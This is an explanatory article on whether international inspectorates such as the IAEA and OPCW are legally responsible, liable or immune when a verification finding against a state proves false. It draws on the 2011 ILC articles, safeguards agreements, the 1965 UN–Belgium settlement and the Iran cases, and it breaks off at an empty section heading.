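# Legal responsibility and immunity of international organizations for false verification findings

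## What a verification finding is and what the law means by responsibility and immunity

Many treaties on weapons and dangerous technology depend on an inspectorate, an international organization or part of one that checks whether states comply. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An inspectorate's work can end in a finding, a formal conclusion by the inspectorate or its governing body about a state's compliance. A contaminated sample or a forged document could lead an organization to report a breach by a state that complied. So could an error in an AI evaluation, which is a test of an AI model or developer that AI agents run wholly or partly and whose result contributes to a finding. After such a false finding, the accused state may face sanctions, lost trade or even a military attack. It will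 want someone to answer for the harm, which might be the organization, the states that acted on the report, the inspectors or the supplier of their tools.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

An IAEA finding starts with a safeguards agreement, the treaty with a state under which the Agency verifies nuclear material. The state declares what it holds. Inspectors count and weigh the material, check seals and cameras, and take swabs that laboratories test for traces of uranium or plutonium. When the results do not match the declaration, the Agency's staff ask the state to explain, and the exchange can go on for years.

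If the state's explanations fail, Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, requires inspectors to report non-compliance to the Director General. The Director General must then pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The report is evidence and does not itself change the state's legal position, and the Board may choose not to act on it. In November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, reported that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The Board did not declare non-compliance until September 2005, when it relied on the breaches in that same report. A finding is therefore a vote by governments on a technical document, and a mistake can occur in either the document or the vote.

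The finding acquires legal effect when the Board votes. If the Board finds non-compliance, the Statute requires it to call on the state to remedy it and to report the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the Agency's assistance, but it cannot order countries to stop trading with the state. The Security Council can, because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter (the chapter on threats to the peace) bind every UN member. In Iran's case, the Council made binding demands in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December. The Council does not have to act, however, and it took no measures after the Board reported Syria in June 2011 over an undeclared reactor.

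The Board can also reach a weaker conclusion. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it may report to the Security Council when the Agency is merely unable to verify that no diversion has taken place. That conclusion is about the Agency's knowledge, so it can be true even if the state is innocent. Strictly speaking, it is then not a false finding, though a bank deciding whether to keep lending to the country may not care about the difference. A bank can also stop lending on the day the Director General's report leaks, before the Board has acted and before anything has legal effect.

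In the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), findings follow an equivalent route from the Technical Secretariat's inspectors through the Director-General to the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference can recommend collective measures and take grave cases to the UN.

### Responsibility, liability, immunity and political accountability

If a verification finding is false, the question of who must answer for it can mean several things, and an accused state that confuses them will bring the wrong claim in the wrong forum.

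Responsibility is the legal consequence of breaching an international obligation, and it includes a duty to make reparation. Safeguards agreements, for instance, oblige the IAEA to protect the commercial secrets its inspectors come across. If the Agency gave a fuel plant's designs to a competitor, it would breach its obligation to the state and owe the state reparation.

In this area of law, liability is a duty to pay for damage whether or not the conduct that caused it was unlawful. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, for example, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage if the satellite falls on someone's house, even if the launch was lawful and nobody was careless.

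Immunity is protection from the jurisdiction of courts. If a company ruined by sanctions sues the IAEA in Vienna, a judge who upholds the Agency's immunity will dismiss the case without deciding whether the finding was true or whether the Agency broke the law. The Agency can waive its immunity, or give it up, in a particular case. In a 1999 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) called immunity "distinct from the issue of compensation" and added that the United Nations may have to bear responsibility for damage its agents cause. Authorized bodies may request advisory opinions, which are binding only where a treaty says so. The International Law Commission (2011), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, cited the Court's passage on compensation as support for the principle that organizations are responsible for their wrongful acts.

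Member states can hold an organization politically accountable without a court ruling or a breach of law. They can question its leaders, cut its budget or vote its leaders out. In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States. No court had found any wrongdoing by Bustani, and an international administrative tribunal later held the dismissal unlawful.

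If an organization is responsible for a false finding but immune from suit, the accused state may have a valid claim but no court in which to bring it.

### The 2011 articles and their two-part test

Whether it has a good claim depends on rules that the International Law Commission wrote. The Commission finished a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001, and that December the UN General Assembly asked it to start on international organizations. In 2002 it appointed the Italian lawyer Giorgio Gaja as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. Gaja wrote eight reports, and governments and organizations commented during the work. The Commission adopted the final text, called the 2011 articles here, on 3 June 2011 and its commentaries two months later.

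Gaja started from the 2001 articles on states and departed from them only where practice, or a real difference between states and organizations, gave a reason to. The changes were often small. For example, Article 3, under which every wrongful act of an organization entails its responsibility, is the first of the 2001 articles with "State" replaced by "international organization".

The core of the text is article 4, which the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) reproduces with the rest. An organization commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions hold:

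1. An action or omission is attributable to the organization under international law.
2. That conduct breaches an international obligation of the organization.

Attribution is the legal rule that determines whose act a piece of conduct is. An organization acts through its organs, such as the IAEA's Board, and through its agents, which are other persons or entities it charges with carrying out one of its functions. The definition of an agent goes back to a 1949 opinion in which the ICJ took the word "in the most liberal sense", regardless of pay or permanent employment. The International Law Commission added that agents need not be natural persons, since organizations also act through other entities.

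The second condition requires a primary obligation, the rule of conduct that the organization must have broken to be responsible. The 2011 articles set out what follows from a breach but do not list these rules, so the claimant has to find the broken rule elsewhere. The International Law Commission pointed to an earlier ICJ opinion on an agreement between the World Health Organization and Egypt. Under that opinion, an organization's obligations can come from general international law, its own constitution, and the agreements it has signed.

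The test for responsibility requires neither a false finding nor damage. A finding can be entirely wrong and still breach nothing if no rule obliged the organization to get it right or to take more care than it did. The International Law Commission took the view that responsibility can arise without material damage unless the particular primary obligation requires it, though Cuba disputes this and regards harm as essential to the definition. So an accused state that can identify a broken rule need not prove lost exports to establish responsibility, although it must prove them to get compensation. If the organization broke no rule, the state has no claim under the articles, however large its losses.

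An organization's responsibility under this test does not rule out that of a state or another organization for the same events.

### Why the articles are not simply the law

The 2011 articles are not a treaty. The International Law Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and consider a convention "at a later stage". In December 2011 the Assembly took note of the articles and commended them to governments and organizations, leaving open whether it would adopt them. It said much the same in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023, according to the Commission's guide to its work. The 2023 resolution went slightly further by expressly putting the idea of a convention on the agenda for 2026.

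The subject returned as item 87 on the provisional agenda, according to the web page *Responsibility of international organizations* of the UN Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. The committee's *Overall Work Programme* (2025) scheduled the debate for 21 October 2026 and the adoption of draft resolutions for 20 November. The drafts then go to the full Assembly, which has passed each of its five resolutions on the articles between 7 and 15 December. On that calendar, the Assembly would not make its 2026 decision until after the first week of December.

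An international organization is bound by its constitution, the treaties it has joined, and general international law. General international law is mostly custom, which is practice that states and organizations follow because they accept it as law. No treaty contains the 2011 articles, and taking note of them did not make them law, so each article binds only as far as it restates custom. A claimant has to show this for each article.

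The two-part test is fairly well supported. The UN Secretary-General accepted its underlying principle in a report on peacekeeping, the ICJ's 1999 opinion also supports it, and even critics rarely dispute it. Support is weaker for some other articles. In the October 2023 debate, which the United Nations' *Addressing Responsibility of International Organizations, Sixth Committee Speakers Argue* summarizes, the United States doubted that the articles on self-defence and countermeasures (normally unlawful acts that a victim takes to make a wrongdoer comply) apply to organizations as they do to states. Iran, which otherwise wants a convention, had similar doubts about these articles and about necessity.

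### Thin practice, and organizations that are not states

Customary law depends on practice, and there is little of it. Finland, speaking for the five Nordic countries in 2023, gave this as a main reason why negotiating a treaty would be premature, and added that new practice was not accumulating quickly. Singapore noted that the Secretary-General's reports did not show courts citing the articles as existing law. Russia replied, in effect, that courts do use them as a guide. Both can be right, since a judge may use the articles as a guide without deciding that they are binding. But for a state that wants to hold an organization to the articles, what matters is whether courts treat them as existing law.

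States in the October 2023 debate split roughly into those that want a convention, including Mexico, Colombia and Cuba, and those that would leave the text as it is. The United States suggested closing the agenda item. Others wanted to settle the future of the 2001 articles on state responsibility first. That may now be a little closer, because in October 2025 the UN Sixth Committee set up a working group on whether to turn those articles into a convention.

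The published summary names an inspectorate only once. Russia listed the OPCW's Technical Secretariat among "illegitimate structures" with "quasi-prosecutorial" powers, and warned that responsibility for their conduct might fall on the United Nations. This argument is legally weak for the OPCW, which is a separate organization with its own legal personality. Under the two-part test, its conduct is attributed to it alone unless some further rule also attributes it to the UN. But the remark shows that at least one government already connects the 2011 articles with verification.

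The other standing complaint is that Gaja's method largely copied the rules for states. In a joint submission to the Commission, fourteen organizations objected to the "excessive alignment" with the 2001 articles and to the thin practice behind the rules. Their best argument is the principle of speciality. Unlike a state, which has general powers, an organization has only the powers its members gave it, for the purposes they had in mind. The UN's secretariat wanted the rules to reflect each organization's structure and functions. The argument has some force for an inspectorate, since states created it to report suspected breaches.

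Alain Pellet (2013) assessed this complaint in *International Organizations Are Definitely Not States*. He had sat on the Commission during the drafting but had also, as legal adviser to the World Tourism Organization, co-signed a severe collective letter against the draft. He agreed that the Commission had taken "the easy way" and had never examined in depth what is peculiar to organizations. But he came to think the criticism about speciality was overdone, because the organizations had offered no practical suggestion for doing better and precedents were too rare to provide one. Article 64 also allows special rules, including an organization's own rules in its dealings with its members, to displace the general ones. Most accused states are members of the inspectorate that accuses them, so a clause in the IAEA's Statute or in a safeguards agreement could matter more to them than anything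 in the 2011 articles.

Pellet found the Commission's approach to paying reparation harder to excuse. The Commission copied the duty of full reparation from the rules for states, but an organization cannot raise taxes or issue currency, and the International Labour Organization warned that a large award could make an organization disappear. In 2007 Pellet proposed an article obliging member states to provide the means to pay. Successive drafts weakened it until members had to do only what the organization's own rules may require of them. If an inspectorate had to compensate a state for a false finding, most of the money would come from its members' contributions, normally including those of the accused state.

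## The view that the organization must answer for a false finding

The organization that made a false finding is the obvious candidate to answer for it. Its inspectors took the samples, its officials wrote the report, its governing body voted, and nobody else can withdraw the result. There is a strong case that the finding was the organization's own act. The case that it must pay the accused state compensation is weaker, and it is weakest when the loss comes from sanctions that somebody else imposed.

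### A legal person with its own duties

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat mediating in Palestine for the United Nations. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN itself could claim damages from the responsible state. The UN Charter does not mention international legal personality for the UN, but the Court inferred it in its 1949 opinion, *Reparation for Injuries*, because the members had given the UN functions and rights that only a separate legal person could exercise.

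The UN was the victim in that case, but a legal person that can hold rights can also owe duties. Miguel de Serpa Soares (2022), the UN's Legal Counsel at the time, called this settled law in his lectures *Responsibility of International Organizations*. He added that the law attributes an organ's decision to the organization, not to the states that voted on it. Twenty-two governments voted for the IAEA Board's resolution on Iran in September 2005, but the finding was legally the Agency's. The UN's legal personality also holds against non-members, so a state outside an organization of this kind can bring a claim against it.

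In its 1980 opinion on the World Health Organization (WHO) and Egypt, the ICJ held that an organization's duties can go beyond the text of its treaties. After Egypt made peace with Israel, Arab members of the WHO wanted to move its regional office out of Alexandria. The WHO's assembly asked the Court whether the notice clause in a 1951 agreement with Egypt applied to such a move. The Court found that the WHO and Egypt had to consult in good faith, negotiate an orderly transfer and allow a reasonable period of notice, although no clause spelled out these duties for the situation. An accused state would want to build on that reasoning, since hardly any treaty text regulates how accurate a finding must be. The hardest part of the claim would be showing that such an unwritten duty extends to accuracy.

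An organization's limited powers do not excuse it from responsibility for a false finding. Pellet drew on a remark in the 1949 opinion that the subjects of a legal system need not be identical in nature, but an inspectorate's powers, however narrow, include reporting on compliance.

### Inspectors act for the organization

Under article 6 of the 2011 articles, anything an organ or agent does in performing its functions counts as an act of the organization, whatever its rank. The International Law Commission saw no reason to distinguish between organs and agents, so a mistake by the Board, the Director General's office or an inspector is equally the Agency's. The organization's rules normally determine a person's functions, though the Commission allowed for exceptional cases in which someone performs a function the rules did not assign. An expert whom a government has fully seconded to the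 inspectorate counts as the inspectorate's own.

Under Article 8, an inspector's conduct is attributed to the organization even if the inspector exceeded their authority or ignored instructions, provided that they acted in an official capacity and within the organization's overall functions. Suppose the manual requires fresh gloves for every swab, and an inspector reuses a pair and carries uranium particles from one plant to the next. The organization cannot defend itself by showing that the inspector broke its rules. The International Monetary Fund accepted, in one of the replies that the International Law Commission (2004) collected from organizations, that attribution may apply even where an official went beyond their authority, failed to follow rules or was negligent.

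The rule exists because an outsider harmed by a disobedient official might otherwise have nobody to claim against. The International Law Commission also relied on a 1962 ICJ opinion about the UN's expenses, in which the Court accepted that an agent's unauthorized act may bind an organization towards outsiders. A vote that the Board had no power to take could therefore be invalid under the Agency's Statute and still make the Agency responsible.

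An agent's private conduct is not attributed to the organization. When the UN's lawyers considered off-duty acts of peacekeepers in 1986, they asked whether the soldier had been acting in a non-official capacity, and treated uniform and location as irrelevant. By that test, an inspector who sells a draft report to a newspaper is probably acting privately. The accused state could still complain that the Agency failed to protect confidential information, since the Commission accepted that an organization may be responsible for off-duty conduct that it had a duty to prevent.

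So with human inspectors, attribution is the easy half of the two-part test. (It is much less easy when a machine produces the result.)

### The damage clause in safeguards agreements

Paragraph 17 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, covers claims between the state and the IAEA for damage "resulting from the implementation of safeguards". The paragraph, headed "International responsibility", requires the parties to settle such claims in accordance with international law. The only exception is damage from a nuclear incident.

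The clause is useful to a claimant mainly because it presupposes that the Agency can owe a state damages. It does not set a standard of care or specify a court, so the claimant must still rely on the general rules, including the requirement of a breach. But it does not cap what the Agency may have to pay, whereas the UN often limits its liability in its agreements with countries that host peacekeepers.

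The history of the clause helps the claimant a little more. In its reply to the International Law Commission, the IAEA said that its Director General had prepared a note in June 1970 on the Agency's international responsibility in relation to safeguards. The note reviewed the safeguards activities that might cause damage, proposed clauses to deal with it, and drew on the reports then available about the responsibility of states. The Agency's own Director General had therefore looked to the rules for states for guidance four decades before organizations complained that the Commission had copied those rules too closely.

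The rest of the model agreement favours reading "the implementation of safeguards" to include a finding, though a sceptic would limit the phrase to acts such as an inspector damaging a pump or holding up a day's production. Paragraph 19 regulates the Board's finding that the Agency cannot verify non-diversion. Paragraph 22 sends disputes about the agreement's application to arbitration but excludes disputes about findings under paragraph 19. That exclusion would be unnecessary if such findings were outside the agreement's application. But the same exclusion denies the accused state an arbitrator who might have heard its claim.

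Practice does not settle the matter. In 2004 the IAEA reported that nobody had ever made a claim against it for violating international law, although Iran has since complained about its conduct. The OPCW also reported no such claims, apart from staff cases, but added that it did not consider them unforeseeable. It had already examined whether it might be liable to member states and third parties for its officials' acts and omissions.

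### What reparation would consist of

If the accused state can show a breach, article 31 entitles it to full reparation for the injury, including moral and material damage. Under article 34, reparation can take the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction, alone or in combination. The Director General considered the same forms in the 1970 note but set satisfaction aside, while conceding that it might sometimes be appropriate.

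The most useful and cheapest remedy for a false finding is for the organization to retract it. A false finding that stays on the record is arguably a continuing wrongful act, which article 30 obliges the organization to end. Article 35 leads to the same result because it requires the organization to restore the earlier situation unless that is materially impossible or wholly disproportionate. The IAEA's Board could not lift the Security Council's sanctions, but it could rescind its resolution, restore any assistance it had cut off, and inform the members, the Council and the General Assembly, all of which it had told of the supposed breach.

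A retraction without reasons might not persuade a bank to start lending again. One that gave reasons would be better, but the explanation could involve safeguards information. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the Agency may publish only summarized information on nuclear material, after a Board decision and with the agreement of the states directly concerned, which an innocent state would presumably give.

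The state may also want a guarantee that the mistake will not happen again, such as a rule that a second laboratory must confirm any incriminating particle. Article 30 provides for such guarantees "if circumstances so require". The International Law Commission found hardly any examples of organizations giving them and thought they were most justified after a pattern of breaches, so one bad sample may not be enough.

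Compensation under article 36 covers any loss that can be measured in money, including lost profits if the claimant proves them, and article 38 adds interest where full reparation requires it. A state can claim for harm to its companies as well as to its treasury. The articles leave open whether a company has rights of its own against the organization.

Article 39 would matter a great deal in practice because it reduces reparation where the injured state contributed to the injury, intentionally or through negligence. The UN applied this idea in the Congo in the 1960s, when it paid less for the shooting of a civilian vehicle because the driver had been negligent. Accused states have rarely cooperated fully with inspectors. A government that diverted no nuclear material may still have lost records, refused access or given two different explanations for the same uranium particles. If that behaviour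 is why the inspectors believed a contaminated sample, the state caused much of its own loss.

Satisfaction means an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret, an apology or something similar. Article 37 bars forms that would humiliate the organization. The Commission's examples include the UN Secretary-General's statements of remorse over Srebrenica and Rwanda, although he did not mention a breach of law in either. Its example closest to a false finding is NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States blamed on a mistake in identifying the building. NATO acknowledged responsibility and expressed regret within days. The United States, not NATO, agreed that year to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

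Under article 32, an organization may not use its own rules to justify refusing reparation, except in its dealings with members. The IAEA's Statute could therefore limit what a member receives for a false finding, but it has no clause that does so. Articles 41 and 42 attach further consequences to gross or systematic breaches of the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on aggression. A mistaken finding falls far short of such a breach, though a finding that an organization fabricated to prepare an invasion might qualify.

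### When others impose the sanctions

The largest losses are usually the hardest to claim, because article 31 covers only injury that the wrongful act caused. The 2011 articles do not define the required causal link. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". It found that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but refused compensation for that breach because it could not conclude that compliance would have averted the genocide. The Court treated its declaration of the breach as sufficient satisfaction.

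In the case of the inspector who reused gloves, the particles lead the Director General to report a breach, the Board votes, the Security Council bans the state's oil exports, and a refinery closes. Under the 2007 standard, the state must show that the refinery would have stayed open if the inspector had changed gloves. This is hard to prove if the Council also had intelligence from its members, or if the state was already in trouble over its missiles.

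Even if the state can show this, the organization will say that the Council chose freely, and it can point to the Council's inaction over Syria. The state's best answer is that findings exist to prompt such choices. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, which has no nuclear inspectors of its own in the country. The procedure was built to make sanctions possible, so it seems odd to call them a remote result of the finding.

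The little practice that exists favours the organization. In its reply to the International Law Commission, the European Commission described how courts divided liability between the European Community and its member states. The main criterion was how much discretion the member state had, and the Community was liable only if its decision had bound the state to act in a certain way. In one case the reply cited, a German engineering consultancy sued the Community over fees owed by Iraq that it had lost after the UN embargo of 1990. In 1998 the Court of First Instance attributed the loss to the Security Council's resolution, not to the Community regulation that implemented it. If the same approach applied to a false finding, the loss would be attributed to the Council's decision and not to the inspectorate, because no inspectorate can bind the Council.

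This was a rule of Community law, as the European Commission itself pointed out, and another court could reject it. But no court has ordered an organization to pay for sanctions that another body imposed based on the organization's report, so the accused state would be asking for something new.

Other losses are easier to connect to the finding. No outside decision intervened if the Board itself cut off technical assistance, or in the case of the costs of additional inspections and the state's own experts. A bank that withdraws its credit on the day the report leaks is a harder case, because the bank made its own decision, though an entirely predictable one. A military attack is the hardest to connect, since the attacking state chose it and will normally have to answer for it.

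It is also unclear how the loss would be divided if the organization and some states shared responsibility. The International Law Commission cautioned that the duty of full reparation does not necessarily apply to an organization in that position, and it offered no formula for dividing the loss.

### Who would pay

Few organizations budget for their own wrongdoing, so one may be unable to pay a large award. In the Commission's view, lack of money does not excuse it. Article 40 therefore requires the organization to take all appropriate measures under its rules to ensure that its members provide the means to pay. The members have to do only what those rules require, and they owe the injured state nothing directly, even if the organization cannot pay. Most governments that commented took this position, as did the OPCW, which had an obvious interest in the question.

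Members may still have a duty to fund the award where no rule mentions one. In 1962 the ICJ judge Gerald Fitzmaurice argued that UN members would have to finance the organization even if the Charter did not require it, because the UN could not do its work otherwise. It is debatable whether his reasoning covers damages as well as running costs.

Belarus and Iran suggested going further. Belarus proposed a special scheme under which members would have to pay if the organization could not, for example where its work involved dangerous resources. Iran, in 2009, accepted that members have no general duty to pay but wanted most of any responsibility to fall on those whose decision-making role had contributed to the injury. Applied to a false finding, Iran's idea would make the governments that secured the vote pay most of the compensation. It would also give every member of the Board a financial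 reason to vote no, even when the evidence was good.

The accused state would help to pay its own compensation, which sounds absurd, but for most states the share would be small. A member that contributes 0.5 per cent of the budget would fund €500,000 of a €100 million award. Getting political approval for the payment would be a much bigger obstacle. Under the IAEA's Statute, a simple majority of the Board can find a state in non-compliance, whereas decisions on the amount of the budget need two-thirds. The governments that voted for the finding would then have to vote for the money, and a little over a third of the votes would be enough to block it.

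The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which supervises the security terms of the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, has paid states substantial sums. In December 1985 an aircraft it had chartered crashed at Gander in Canada, killing 248 American soldiers and eight crew. The MFO told the International Law Commission that it had paid the United States $19,678,100 in 1990, mainly to reimburse expenses arising from the deaths. Egypt and Israel had agreed to pledge extra money, but the MFO did not need it because it could use the proceeds of related lawsuits, the interest on them and its operating funds. In 1999 it settled a Canadian claim over a crashed helicopter entirely from insurance.

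Both payments rested on clauses in agreements with the countries that supplied the troops and equipment, so neither required proof of a wrongful act under general international law. But they show that even a small organization can pay if it has accepted the duty in advance and insured the risk. Insurers would find it much harder to price the loss of a country's oil exports than the loss of a helicopter, whose cost they know.

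### The 1965 settlement with Belgium

The best-known case of an international organization compensating a state for harm done by its personnel is the UN's operation in the Congo, where UN troops injured Belgian nationals and damaged their property, particularly in the province of Katanga. On 20 February 1965, Secretary-General U Thant and Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, settled the claims by letter. The United Nations' *Exchange of letters constituting an agreement relating to the settlement of claims* (1965) records a payment of $1.5 million to the Belgian government, which had to distribute the money, in "outright and final settlement". The agreement came into force on 17 May 1965, when Belgium notified the UN that its parliament had assented.

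UN officials had examined the individual claims beforehand, and the UN promised to give Belgium a list of the cases for which it accepted financial responsibility. U Thant also stated the principle that the UN would not evade responsibility where its agents had "caused unjustifiable damage to innocent parties". Those words are broad enough to cover an inspectorate that ruins an innocent country's trade. The International Law Commission treated the payment as reparation for breaches of international law, and cited similar settlements with Greece, Italy, Luxembourg and Switzerland, among others.

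The amount of the settlement is harder to interpret. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation des actes internationaux suivants* (1965) put the settlement before parliament together with another agreement of the same date, on accounts from the UN's administration of former Belgian military bases in the Congo. Because the two agreements were concluded on the same day, the $1.5 million may reflect bargaining as well as a legal valuation of the damage.

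The settlement is a good precedent for the procedure an accused state might follow, in which an organization pays a government a negotiated lump sum without going to court. It is a much weaker precedent for the substance of the claim, because UN personnel had physically harmed the Belgians, and U Thant later linked the UN's payments to the conventions that protect civilians and their property in wartime. A state harmed by a false report has no comparable body of rules to cite.

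The terms would also have excluded most of its losses. The United Nations refused to pay for damage that third parties had caused, even where the victims had claimed against the UN. That exclusion would clearly cover losses from sanctions imposed by other governments. U Thant made the payment without prejudice to the UN's privileges and immunities, so Belgium gained no right to take the UN to court.

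## The view that an honest error breaches no obligation

An accused state could lose even if the organization admits that its inspector carried particles from one plant to the next on reused gloves, that the Board believed the result and that the finding was false. Unless the state can name an obligation that the organization broke, there is no wrongful act and no duty to pay. As the law stands, this defence would probably succeed against a claim over a careful, honest mistake. It is weaker if the organization was careless, misread the treaty or refused to hear the state.

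### No general duty to be right

Under article 10 of the 2011 articles, an organization breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's origin or character. The truth about the state's uranium is therefore relevant only if a rule makes it so. Under article 11, the obligation must also have bound the organization when it acted. If the IAEA makes a second laboratory test compulsory next year, this year's single test does not become unlawful.

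Binding rules of this kind are scarce, as Klabbers argued in *Responsibility as Opportunism* (2022). Organizations join few treaties, and only the European Union has joined a human rights convention. In its opinion on the WHO and Egypt, the ICJ said that "general rules of international law" bind organizations. Klabbers takes this phrase to mean the basics of the system, such as the law of treaties, while others take it to mean all of customary law. Even the wider reading would not help an accused state much, because no established custom requires an inspectorate's findings to be correct.

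The scarcity argument is weaker for the IAEA than for most organizations, since the Agency has a treaty with nearly every state it inspects. Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that a state does not accept safeguards simply by joining the Agency. It has to consent to them, usually in a safeguards agreement, so that agreement is the first place to look for a breached obligation.

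The Agency's internal rules are a less promising basis for finding a breach. Article 10 covers obligations that an organization owes its members under its own rules, but the International Law Commission, in its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), did not decide whether every such rule counts as international law. It noted a view that certain administrative regulations do not. A rule about gloves in a sampling manual looks very much like an administrative regulation, so an inspector could break it without breaching any obligation that the accused state can rely on.

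### What the model agreement promises an inspected state

The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, does give the Agency duties towards the state. The main ones are these:

- Paragraph 4: implement safeguards in a manner designed to avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development or interfering unduly in its nuclear activities.
- Paragraph 5: take every precaution to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information.
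- Paragraph 6: take full account of technological developments in safeguards, and use means such as statistical techniques and random sampling.
- Paragraph 7: make independent measurements, and take due account of how well the state's own accounting system works.
- Paragraph 8: require only the minimum information needed, and examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises if it asks.
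- Paragraph 9: obtain the state's consent to the inspectors, and keep inconvenience and disturbance to a minimum.
- Paragraph 19: before acting on a finding that it cannot verify non-diversion, consider how much assurance its safeguards have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

No item on this list is a promise that the Agency's conclusions will be correct. A claimant would be most drawn to paragraph 4, because a false finding can hamper a country's development far more than any inspection. But that paragraph is about working in a way that aims to avoid such harm, and it does not guarantee that the harm will never occur.

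Paragraph 30 favours the organization more directly. It requires the technical conclusion of verification to be a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant, "giving the limits of accuracy of the amounts stated". The parties therefore expected error and agreed that it would be reported.

The arithmetic shows why they had to. Inspectors add a plant's receipts to its opening stock, then subtract its shipments and its closing stock. Even at an honest plant the answer is rarely zero, because every weighing is slightly off. Suppose the errors average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 2 kg. If inspectors ask questions whenever more than 3.3 kg seems to be missing, an honest plant will set off an alarm about one year in twenty. Raising the threshold to 4.7 kg reduces that to about one year in a hundred, but the chance of noticing a real theft of 4 kg falls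 from about 64 per cent to 36 per cent. Better scales would improve both figures, though no scale brings the errors to zero. (Any test with an error rate involves the same trade-off, an AI evaluation included.)

An alarm only starts an inquiry, and most discrepancies have ordinary explanations. Still, the Agency could not guarantee that an honest state would never come under suspicion.

### A finding that is accurate about an innocent state

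A paragraph 19 finding is even harder to challenge, because the statement that the Agency "is not able to verify" non-diversion can be true even when the state has diverted nothing. The finding would be inaccurate only if the Agency had in fact been able to verify non-diversion, for instance because the camera footage it thought was missing was in its own files.

The drafters chose this wording deliberately. According to Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, the Secretariat's draft of the paragraph mentioned compliance, but the reference was removed after intensive consultations with member states. They point out that the final text is broad enough to cover a state whose nuclear plants are in a war zone that inspectors cannot safely enter. Such a state might have been invaded and have done nothing wrong.

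Iran's bombed sites are a current example of lost access. Iran has not let inspectors into them since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reported from the Board's November meeting in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. While this continues, the Agency cannot verify what happened to the material there, whether or not anyone diverted it. This example is less innocent because Iran chose to refuse access, but the Agency's inability to verify does not depend on who caused it. By October the Agency had already reported Iran to the Security Council again, as the Arms Control Association describes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

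A finding of non-compliance is a stronger statement, but it does not necessarily mean that the state wants a bomb. Comprehensive safeguards agreements do not use the term "non-compliance", and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that member states have never tried to agree on a definition. The Agency's glossary, which has no legal status, defines it as a violation of the safeguards agreement. By that definition, a state that forgot to declare an old shipment of uranium may be non-compliant. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, warned against treating such a finding as proof of a secret weapons programme.

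This, or something close to it, happened in June 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the Director General's report of 31 May contained clear evidence of safeguards violations but none of a current illicit nuclear programme. On 12 June the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cited uranium particles at undeclared places that Iran had not credibly explained, missing nuclear material and equipment, and Iran's failure to apply a rule on early notice of new plants. Israel attacked the next day. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it as a justification for war. The resolution would not be false even if the governments that attacked read far too much into it, and no clause of the model agreement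 obliges the Agency to prevent misreading.

### Which errors could breach a duty

Whether a mistake is unlawful depends on where in the process it occurred.

A measurement error, such as one caused by a miscalibrated scale or a contaminated swab, is the least likely to breach an obligation. Paragraph 30 is based on the assumption that such errors happen. The state would have a better argument for breach if the Agency had reported a shortage without its limits of accuracy, or had copied someone else's figure when paragraph 7 required an independent measurement.

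An error of inference is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct data. For example, the particles might have been in the plant because they arrived on second-hand equipment, but the Agency concluded that the state had enriched uranium. The claimant would want a rule on how much proof the Agency needs. DIPublico's *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited* proposes proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard it takes from the ICJ's practice in cases of exceptional gravity such as genocide. The Agency's November 2011 report on Iran, which relied on the "overall credibility" of documents about weapons work, would not meet that standard.

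Requiring certainty is fair for a court but hard to apply to an inspectorate. Paragraph 28 of the model agreement makes the *timely* detection of diversion the objective of safeguards, and a body that waits for certainty will usually be late. Inspectors cannot be certain of a state's innocence either. Hans Blix, Director General until 1997, told the Board that no safeguards system could provide absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. The agreement sets no standard of proof, so a mistaken inference would probably breach a duty only if it were unreasonable or dishonest.

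An error of law is riskier for the organization. If the Agency demands something the safeguards agreement does not entitle it to, it may breach the agreement even if its lawyers sincerely believed it was entitled, because the test under article 10 is whether the act conformed to the obligation. A mistaken legal opinion in a report is probably not a breach by itself. The state has to point to something the Agency did because of the opinion, such as requiring more information than paragraph 8 allows.

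The state has its clearest case when the error is procedural. Suppose the laboratory result reaches the Board in the morning, the state asks for two weeks to have its own half of the sample tested, and the Board makes a paragraph 19 finding and reports it to the Security Council that afternoon. The Board has breached the agreement by denying the state a reasonable opportunity to reassure it, even if the finding is accurate. If the state seeks compensation, the Board will say that it would have voted the same way two weeks later, and if that is true, the state may get little more than a declaration that it was wronged. The arbitration clause excludes disputes about these findings, so the state would need another forum even to obtain the declaration.

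### The dispute over Iran and the word "all"

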